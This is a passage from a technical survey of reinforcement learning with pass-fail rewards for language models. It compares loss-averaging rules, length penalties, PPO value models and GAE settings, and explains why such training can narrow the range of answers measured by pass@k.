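$g_i$ is attempt i's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, summed over all its tokens. On the first update after sampling, the main averaging rules differ only in what they multiply $g_i$ by. *ΔL Normalization* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares three existing rules and adds a fourth. M is a constant, usually the maximum answer length, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

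| Rule | Update from a group of G attempts |
|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{g_i}{L_i}$ |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | $\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i L_i}$ |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | $\frac{1}{GM}\sum_i g_i$ |
| ΔL normalisation | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}\, g_i$ |

Dividing by a constant preserves the direction of the policy gradient. Averaging over all tokens gives every token in the group the same weight, so it doesn't bias training toward short passes or long failures either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *λ-GRPO* that within a group, this averaging differs from division by a constant only by a factor that depends on the group's mean length. Prompts with long answers count for less if the software averages over each group separately, but not if it averages over the whole batch, because the factor is then the same for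 every prompt in the batch.

DAPO's rule is still biased, according to He and colleagues, because its updates shrink as answers grow. Doubling the length of every answer halves the update, in GRPO as well as in DAPO. Common optimisers offset much of this shrinkage by rescaling the gradient, but they cannot correct GRPO's uneven treatment of short and long answers.

ΔL normalisation is unbiased only in a limited sense. The proof treats lengths as fixed and assumes that short and long answers give the same gradient on average, but length is part of the answer the policy generates. With α = 1, the rule is GRPO's update multiplied by the harmonic mean of the group's lengths and divided by M. It stops the updates from shrinking, but a 100-token answer still gets ten times the weight per token of a 1,000-token answer in the same group.

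**Variance.** A long answer's gradient adds up many random token choices, so it is noisier. He and colleagues sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the variance of $g_i$ grew roughly in proportion to length. If it is exactly proportional, the noise relative to the size of the average update is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/L_i}} \ \text{ for GRPO}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i L_i}}{G} \ \text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO},$$

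in the same units. For two answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens this gives 9.5 and 16.6. ΔL normalisation matches GRPO's 9.5 with α = 1 and comes close to it, at 9.7, with α = 0.75. If all answers are equally long, the rules are equally noisy.

He and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen2.5 models with the same advantages and changing only the averaging. In the CountDown task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test problems.

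| Task and model | Per answer | All tokens | Constant | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B | 81.1% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| CountDown, 7B | 82.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

On CountDown, where the policy often hit the token limit, the two noisier rules performed worst, and their entropy often jumped just as performance dropped. On mathematics, the three older rules scored within a point of one another. Lower noise therefore seems to have mattered more than an unbiased direction on CountDown, and to have made little difference on mathematics.

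Wang and colleagues' method instead learns how much weight to give long answers during training. Its mean scores across eight mathematics benchmarks were 37.8%, 43.8% and 53.5% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Per-answer averaging scored 35.9%, 42.8% and 51.8%, and averaging over all tokens differed from those scores by at most 0.6 points.

### Longer failures and balanced averaging

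Averaging over all tokens gives failures more total weight when they are longer than passes. GRPO's advantages balance passes against failures, but counting every token equally makes the totals depend on length as well. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule multiplies the average push from passes by their mean length and the average push from failures by theirs. If passes average 500 tokens and failures 1,000, the failures get twice the total weight.

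This imbalance, which Huang and colleagues call a bias, doesn't mean the gradient estimate is wrong. Dr. GRPO has it too, because a longer answer contains more choices and the true gradient includes all of them. But the imbalance can make training less stable. Huang and colleagues instead average over all tokens in the passing attempts and, separately, over all tokens in the failing attempts, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of attempts in each group. This restores the balance between passes and failures, while tokens in long and short passes still count equally.

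They trained two models on two collections of mathematics problems, with groups of 16, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks after 500 steps:

| Model and training problems | Per answer | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

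The rules differed less at their peaks, by at most 1.3 points. Averaging over all tokens reached higher peaks than per-answer averaging with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but ended lower with Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the answer lengths they recorded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which increases the disadvantage of per-answer averaging. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between failed and passing answers, which increases the disadvantage of averaging over all tokens.

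### Can training be both unbiased and indifferent to length?

An averaging rule cannot both make the average update follow the gradient of the pass rate p and give long and short answers equal influence. To follow that gradient, the rule must apply the same multiplier to every answer's full gradient, and a 1,000-token answer's gradient has ten times as many terms as a 100-token answer's. To give them equal influence, the rule must use a smaller multiplier for longer answers, which changes the direction of the update.

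In July 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues stated this conflict as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. As the title indicates, the theorem concerns rewards for whole answers. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, says Ding and Zhang's paper studies whether a correct gradient and neutrality towards length are compatible for different classes of policy. The theorem depends on explicit realizability assumptions, which concern what the policies in a class can represent.

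Such assumptions matter because some policies escape the conflict. For pass-fail rewards, Schwab derives the average update with division by length:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{L}\, s\right] = c\,\nabla p + p(1-p)\,\big(C_{\text{pass}} - C_{\text{fail}}\big).$$

Here R is the mark, L is the length, s is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and c is a positive number. $C_{\text{pass}}$ is the covariance between 1/L and s among passing answers, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the same covariance among failing ones. If all passes have one length and all failures have another, both covariances are zero and the update points exactly along ∇p, even if failures are ten times as long as passes. In language models, length nearly always varies among the passes or among the failures, so this exception has little practical use.

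A biased update can still raise the pass rate, as long as the last term in the formula does not outweigh the first. Schwab gives an example in which it does. A policy has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 |
| Short pass | 10% | 1 |
| Long pass | 80% | 100 |

Dividing by length gives the short pass 100 times the weight per step of the long one. The update raises the score of the short pass and lowers the scores of the other two answers. The long pass's score falls more than the failure's, so the failure becomes more likely. With these probabilities, the pass rate falls only if the long answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short pass. Schwab also checked 1,176 policies with three answers of this kind. The pass rate fell for none of them at length ratios up to 10, and for 13% at a ratio of 100.

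A training run can recover from an early step in the wrong direction. In a simulated task with nine possible paths, dividing by length first lowered the average reward from 0.855 to 0.850. By the end of the run, the reward had reached 0.971, compared with 0.955 without the division. Schwab designed the task to produce the initial drop and didn't train a language model, so the results show only that such a recovery is possible and don't indicate how common it is.

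Another solution is to change what training compares. *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes constructing pairs of equal-length answers instead of correcting the loss. Dividing by length then only changes the scale.

### Answers cut off at the token limit

Every run has a maximum answer length. The software cuts off any attempt that reaches it, usually before the final answer, and the verifier fails the attempt even if the reasoning was sound. The lost reward discourages long answers, but this pressure is weak under GRPO's averaging, which gives the longest answers the smallest weight per token.

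The DAPO recipe offers two treatments. One ignores the cut-off answers in the loss. The other subtracts a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a penalty of this kind:

$$\min\left\{0,\ 0.3 \times \frac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}}) - L}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right\}.$$

With a limit of 32,768 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, an answer receives no length penalty up to 28,672 tokens, a penalty of 0.15 at 30,720 and a penalty of 0.3 at the limit.

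Ignoring cut-off answers and gradually penalising long ones both came with gains in Yu and colleagues' ablation, described earlier, but in experiments by He and colleagues on CountDown, neither helped when added to the rest of DAPO. Ignoring cut-off answers produced the longest answers, probably because nothing discouraged the policy from running past the limit. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which left the policy less room to explore. The limit in these runs was only 3,072 tokens and the penalty began at 1,024, so it affected answers of ordinary length. Starting the penalty closer to the limit might have done less harm.

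### Penalties for long answers

Many developers want shorter answers because each token takes time and money to generate. They can add a length term to the reward. The main choice is whether it also applies to wrong answers. According to He and colleagues, Moonshot AI's model Kimi k1.5 was trained with extra reward for short correct answers and a penalty for long incorrect ones. The later method GRPO-LEAD adjusts the reward only for correct answers, using an exponential function of length. Another method, ShortRL, does not adjust the reward for answers of moderate length.

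*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) contains two formulas that show the difference. The first applies to every answer:

$$\text{mark} + \alpha \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\bar L - L_i}{L_i},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the group's mean length and α now sets the strength of the length term. If the mean is 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 200 tokens earns the full bonus of α. On a prompt that the policy can't solve, giving up early is then the best strategy. The second formula gives wrong answers nothing and correct ones

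$$1 + \alpha\left[\frac{2}{1+e^{-z_i}} - 1\right], \qquad z_i = \frac{\bar L_{\text{pass}} - L_i}{\operatorname{std}(L_{\text{pass}})},$$

so it compares each correct answer only with the other correct ones. For two correct answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens, the term in brackets is +0.46 and −0.46.

Even a length penalty limited to correct answers can make some of them less likely. *QLPO* (2026) points out that GRPO recomputes the group's mean after the penalty, so a long correct answer can end up with a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass. Six are short and earn 1, the seventh is long and earns 0.7, and the failure earns 0. The mean is 0.84, so training makes the long correct answer less likely. If all eight pass, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge even a tiny penalty.

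The loss in accuracy from shortening answers depends on the method and the task. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to GSM8K's simple word problems by 77%, with a 1.1% loss in performance. A competing method shortened them by 68%, with a 4.3% loss.

The token limit also matters. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes a method that ranks correct answers partly by length. Loosening its length constraint during training steadily improved performance. But when the researchers capped answer length at test time, the version trained without any length ranking lost the most accuracy, because it relied on long answers to get problems right.

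## How does PPO treat a pass-fail reward?

Like GRPO, PPO receives only one reward, at the end of the answer. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, but PPO uses its value model's predictions to give each token its own. When the reward is 1 or 0, each prediction estimates the probability that the current policy will pass if it continues from the text so far.

### Spreading one mark over an answer

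Let $V_t$ be the prediction just before the policy writes token t of an answer with T tokens. The prediction error for token t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token t and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. A pass-fail reward R arrives only at the last token, after which there is nothing left to predict. With γ = 1, the error is therefore $R - V_T$ for the last token and $V_{t+1} - V_t$ for all the others. Each error is the amount by which one token raised or lowered the predicted chance of passing.

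PPO usually combines these errors by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from work by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, on simulated robots learning to run and stand up. GAE adds up the errors from token t onwards, with less weight on later ones:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

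The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a passing answer has four steps, and treat each step as one token:

| Step | Predicted chance before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.69 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

With λ = 0, each advantage is just that step's own error. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

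$$A_t = R - V_t,$$

the final mark minus the predicted value. Step 2 was a mistake that step 3 repaired, yet with λ = 1 it gets +0.40 because the answer passed. Other attempts correct this. If the prediction of 0.3 is right, only 30% of attempts that take step 2 go on to pass, and its average advantage is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3. Setting λ to 0 gives −0.3 every time, with far less noise, but the figure is only as good as the value model.

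### How far back the mark reaches

The final error has weight $\lambda^{100}$ in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. For λ = 0.95, a common default from robot control and video games, this weight is about 0.006, and at 1,000 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The weights $0.95^l$ add up to only 20, so the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on predictions for the next few dozen tokens. This is harmless if the value model is accurate, because its prediction 50 tokens later already reflects how such answers usually end. If the value model is inaccurate, the mark has too little weight to correct its errors.

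The same decay can weaken the value model's training. The target for $V_t$ is usually $V_t + A_t$, so with λ = 0.95 the target for an early token depends mostly on the model's own predictions for slightly later tokens. With λ = 1, the target is the pass-fail reward.

Recipes for long reasoning therefore set λ at or near 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) used γ = λ = 1 with rewards of 1 and 0. The training reward rose quickly and stayed stable, whereas with λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer lengths became unstable. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model from the same base, which scored 47.0%. Setting γ below 1 shortened answers; even γ = 0.999 reduces the value of a pass 1,000 tokens away to 0.37.

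### What a wrong value model can do

With λ = 1, an inaccurate value model adds noise but no bias. Its prediction $V_t$ is a valid baseline even when it is wrong, because it depends only on the text before token t. With λ below 1, later predictions partly replace the outcome. Those predictions depend on the token the policy has just chosen, so their errors can introduce bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider this bias worse than noise, because averaging over more samples reduces noise but not bias.

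Suppose the policy can continue a solution with a confident phrase or a tentative one, and passes half the time with either. The value model overrates confidence: it predicts 0.5 before the phrase, 0.7 after the confident one and 0.3 after the tentative one. If it takes n tokens to return to 0.5, the confident phrase gets an average advantage of

$$0.2\,(1-\lambda^n),$$

and the tentative one gets the same amount with a minus sign. For λ = 0.95 and n = 100 this is 0.199, nearly the full error. Training makes the policy sound more confident without making it pass more often. With λ = 1 both averages are zero.

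A group mean cannot cause this error, since it contains only actual marks and every token gets the same baseline, but it is noisy. For a pass rate of 50%, *Le Critique* (2026) puts the typical error of a leave-one-out mean at 0.19 with 8 attempts and 0.13 with 16. Even with more attempts, the group mean stays the same as an answer develops. If an attempt reaches a point from which the policy passes 90% of the time, a group mean of 0.5 still gives the remaining tokens a weight of +0.5 for a pass or −0.5 for a fail. An accurate value model gives them +0.1 or −0.9, which cuts the average squared weight from 0.25 to 0.09.

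### VC-PPO and value pretraining

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied a case where a biased value model ruined training. They applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with λ = 0.95 and a value model copied from a reward model, both standard choices at the time. Answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

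The copied model had learned to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. Its predictions therefore rose along an answer even when the reasoning was not improving. This made the errors positive on average, and early tokens had inflated advantages because their advantages summed more of these errors. The verifier did not favour short answers, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse in length to these inflated advantages.

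Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

1. **Value pretraining.** Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy stays fixed and writes answers, and the value model learns to predict their final marks.
2. **Separate settings of λ.** The value model learns with λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. The paper calls this decoupled GAE.

The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

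| Method | λ for the value model | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | none | none | 35.8% |

Accuracy also depended on the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps caused overfitting.

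They also argue that an arbitrary value model adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation removes only the baseline $V_t$, not the value model's later predictions. The gain from λ = 0.95 or 0.99 therefore depends on a reasonably accurate value model. This may be why Hu, Zhang and colleagues found λ = 1 better than 0.95. Their value model started with a randomly initialised output layer and had no pretraining, so relying on its predictions was riskier. They also sampled 8,192 attempts per step, which averages out much of the noise that a lower λ would remove.

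### VAPO and length-adaptive λ

A month later, many of the same ByteDance researchers published a larger recipe. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes from VC-PPO and made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights on the errors add up to about αl, so each advantage effectively covers roughly the next 5% of the answer, however long it is. The final error still has a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, at the first token of any long answer. Early tokens therefore still depend on the value model, which can learn directly from the mark because its own λ is 1.

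The researchers removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate settings of λ | 33% |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| Without an extra supervised loss on passing answers | 54% |
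| Without repeated attempts at each prompt | 55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| DAPO | 50% |

Removing each of the three changes to the value model and GAE caused three of the four largest losses. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but full VAPO beats ordinary PPO by only 55, so the components' effects depend on one another. The value model does not account for all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, since VAPO also has a supervised loss on passing answers and DAPO does not. Three repeated runs of VAPO all peaked at 60% to 61%.

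### Dividing by a batch or by a group

After computing advantages with GAE, PPO implementations commonly normalise them over the whole batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, unlike in GRPO.

Suppose a batch contains equally many attempts at two prompts, with pass rates of 50% and 5%. If we centre each mark on its prompt's pass rate, the marks for the two prompts have variances of 0.25 and 0.0475, and the standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.386. The update factor below is the multiplier of $\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}$ in a large group.

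| Division | Difficulty weight at 50% | Difficulty weight at 5% | Update factor at 50% | Update factor at 5% | Ratio of update factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| By the batch's 0.386 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 5.3 |
| By each group's own 0.5 or 0.218 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The batch divisor makes both updates larger by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The per-prompt divisor more than doubles the hard prompt's weight relative to the other prompt's. However, the batch divisor changes from step to step, so a prompt can count for more in one batch than in the next.

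*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines batch normalisation with a policy gradient that needs no value model. Its basic version, which can work with one attempt per prompt, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, 0.275 in the example. This keeps the two difficulty weights equal but adds noise. Before division, the average squared weight on the hard prompt is 0.098, compared with 0.0475 when that prompt's own pass rate is the baseline. *BASIS* (2026) also reports that the batch-mean baseline estimates prompts' values much less accurately than the BASIS method does. A second version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean first and then normalises over the batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as tool use, where many attempts carry no information.

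Their argument against per-group division is partly theoretical. They prove that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the advantage, because each reward also affects that standard deviation. They also warn that the advantage can become extremely large when rewards are nearly equal. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, and the warning does not apply to pass-fail rewards, whose advantages never exceed 2.65 in a group of eight.

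In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model that used Python to solve mathematics problems, the second version averaged 24.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. It also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the normalisation may not explain the whole gain. The difference was larger in a test with only 30 training questions, all from AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95% on those questions but had a pass@16 of only 0.4% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 40% respectively. With so few questions, this test mainly measures memorisation. In Ge and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, only the smaller model did better with per-prompt division, so neither divisor has a consistent advantage.

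### Do value models repay their cost?

A value model takes memory and compute, while GRPO spends compute on extra attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, try to avoid both costs by treating the whole answer as a single action. Their value model sees only the prompt and predicts the chance of passing. Every token then gets the advantage

$$A = R - V(\text{prompt}),$$

and one attempt per prompt is enough. They trained two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

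| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |

SPPO scored only about one point higher than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster. The value model in these runs was as large as the policy. When the 7B policy was paired with a 1.5B value model instead, memory use fell by 12.8% and the average score was slightly higher, at 58.6%. Predicting whether the policy will solve a problem therefore seems to need a much smaller model than solving it.

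The reason for PPO's weakness here is less clear. Wang, Li and colleagues blame its token-by-token value model, which distinguished passing answers from failing ones only near the end of the answer. But their PPO runs used λ = 1, which prevents the final reward from decaying and makes even a poor value model a valid baseline. They did not compare SPPO with VC-PPO or VAPO.

SPPO's own value model was far from accurate. On 200 test prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured pass rates, and it predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved. Wang, Li and colleagues note that a rare pass still gets a strong positive advantage. However, at a true pass rate of 2%, a prediction of 0.5 gives a pass an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5, whereas an accurate prediction would give +0.98 and −0.02. This makes the average squared advantage about 13 times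 larger than it would be with an accurate prediction.

*EVPO* (2026) offers a way to tell during training whether a value model is worth using. It measures explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}.$$

A negative value means that subtracting the predictions adds more variation than it removes, so a constant baseline would do better. In the paper's experiments, the sign reliably predicted whether the value model helped or hurt. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts VC-PPO's pretraining and λ = 1 but finds them insufficient to produce good predictions, and proposes value models that generate text before giving an estimate.

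Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when batches were small. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook PPO runs with a low λ, which rely heavily on the value model's later predictions, and matched runs with a high λ, which rely on them only lightly. This is as expected, since a larger batch averages out GRPO's noise but cannot correct a biased value model. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

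## Why can training on pass or fail narrow the range of answers?

Training on pass-fail rewards usually raises pass@1, whether the baseline comes from a value model or from a group. But for large k, pass@k often stops improving, and it sometimes falls below the untrained model's. Suppose a model passes each of two problems 20% of the time, and after training it passes the first 90% of the time and never passes the second. Pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

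### How often pass@k falls

Shao and colleagues noticed this pattern while developing GRPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for it systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained on mathematics, programming and visual problems with their starting models, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Training a 7-billion-parameter model raised its pass rate to nearly 100% on many Minerva problems, but also increased the number it never solved.

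Yue and colleagues also ran six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, on the same 2,000 mathematics problems. During training, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On held-out problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, so the choice among these six algorithms made little difference. Sampling 32 attempts per prompt instead of 8 helped only slightly. None of the six gives hard prompts as much weight as MaxRL, which in most of its tests kept pass@k above the untrained model's at high k.

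By contrast, DeepSeek's supervised training of a 7B model on solutions written by another model, R1, gave it a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

### Does training add anything new?

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only raises the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce. Akgül and colleagues support this conclusion with a comparison of the most likely next token under a base model and its trained version, given the same text. The two differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was on average the base model's second choice. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

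But small changes at single tokens can have a large combined effect. If a solution needs the base model's second-choice token at ten particular points, each with a probability of 30%, the model produces all ten in about six of every million attempts. Training that turned those tokens into first choices would make the problem solvable in practice, even though none of them was new.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k because a base model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They counted an attempt as a pass only if an 8B language model, which checked each solution several times, also judged its reasoning correct. With ordinary pass@k, the 32B base model caught up with the DAPO-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed ahead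 under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024, but it showed no improvement on Minerva and little on two easier benchmarks.

Lucky guesses cannot explain the whole decline. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of those problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

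Results from Decugis and colleagues show that pass@k does not have to fall. They trained two models on programming problems with Dr. GRPO, after supervised training on worked solutions:

| Model and test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@100, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 15.2% → 37.4% | 52.2% → 62.5% |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 37.5% → 62.0% | 69.0% → 83.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 21.3% → 24.6% | 70.8% → 68.3% |

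The small fall on AIME is within the reported spread. On LiveCodeBench the 32B model's lead shrank from 14.7 points at k = 100 to 12.5 at k = 200, so the curves might still cross at a much larger k. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title adds "Beyond the Base Model".

### Every policy that always passes earns the same reward

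*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the loss of variety to the reward. If a prompt has a thousand correct answers, a policy that always repeats one of them has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its attempts over all thousand. Infinitely many policies reach this maximum, and the reward does not favour any of them over the others.

Which one training reaches then depends on the path it takes, and a small calculation shows that the path favours answers that are already common. Take a policy with one adjustable score per answer that starts with probabilities of 30% and 10% on two passing answers and 60% on a failing one. The gradient of the pass rate p with respect to an answer's score is

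$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - p\big),$$

so the score of the commoner passing answer initially rises three times as fast as that of the rarer one. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the ratio between the two passing answers grows from 3:1 to 8:1 by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 24:1 at 99%. A difficulty weight multiplies all three gradients by the same factor, so with large groups GRPO and MaxRL would follow the same path at different speeds.

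This narrowing can lower pass@k on other prompts, though not on this one, which the policy now nearly always passes. If algebra solves most training problems and the policy stops using geometry, pass@k falls on a test problem that only geometry solves.

### The filtered base model

A KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that always pass. For a policy q, a base model a and a penalty coefficient β, the objective is

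$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a).$$

The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

$$q_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of every passing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the failing ones and leaves the proportions among the passing answers unchanged. As β approaches zero, the probability of a failing answer also approaches zero, leaving the base model restricted to its passing answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This model gives each passing answer $y$ the probability $a(y)/p_0$, where $a(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base model and $p_0$ is the base model's pass rate. Of all policies that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

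To reach a 90% pass rate, β has to be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The values used in practice are much smaller. DeepSeekMath uses 0.04, which makes the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ about 72 billion, so the ideal policy is almost exactly the filtered model. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing by the standard deviation, which at least doubles the weight of the reward.

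In theory, then, even a weak penalty preserves the base model's variety, but in practice it may not. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. Dymetman's explanation for such failures is that the policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. To reproduce that model token by token, a policy has to multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the chance that the answer will pass after that token, and then rescale. This requires an accurate estimate of that chance at every step, which is far harder than memorising one correct answer.

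Dymetman illustrates the consequence with five possible answers, of which the first three pass. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The last three columns of this table give the objective's value for four policies.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers | Pass rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
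| Close to filtered | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Mostly one answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.968 |
| Always the first answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.977 |

The filtered model scores highest in every column. If the policy cannot reach it, the best of the other three depends on β. At β = 0.1, the varied policy in the second row is best. Below about β = 0.064, the policy that mostly repeats one answer scores higher than the varied policy, because its 5 extra points of pass rate outweigh its larger divergence. At β = 0.01, the policy with a single answer scores higher than both.

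### A three-token experiment

Dymetman also trained a very small model in which this happens. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy picks the third token based only on the second, so it can't use the first token, which the third has to match.

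At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. It gave almost no probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability.

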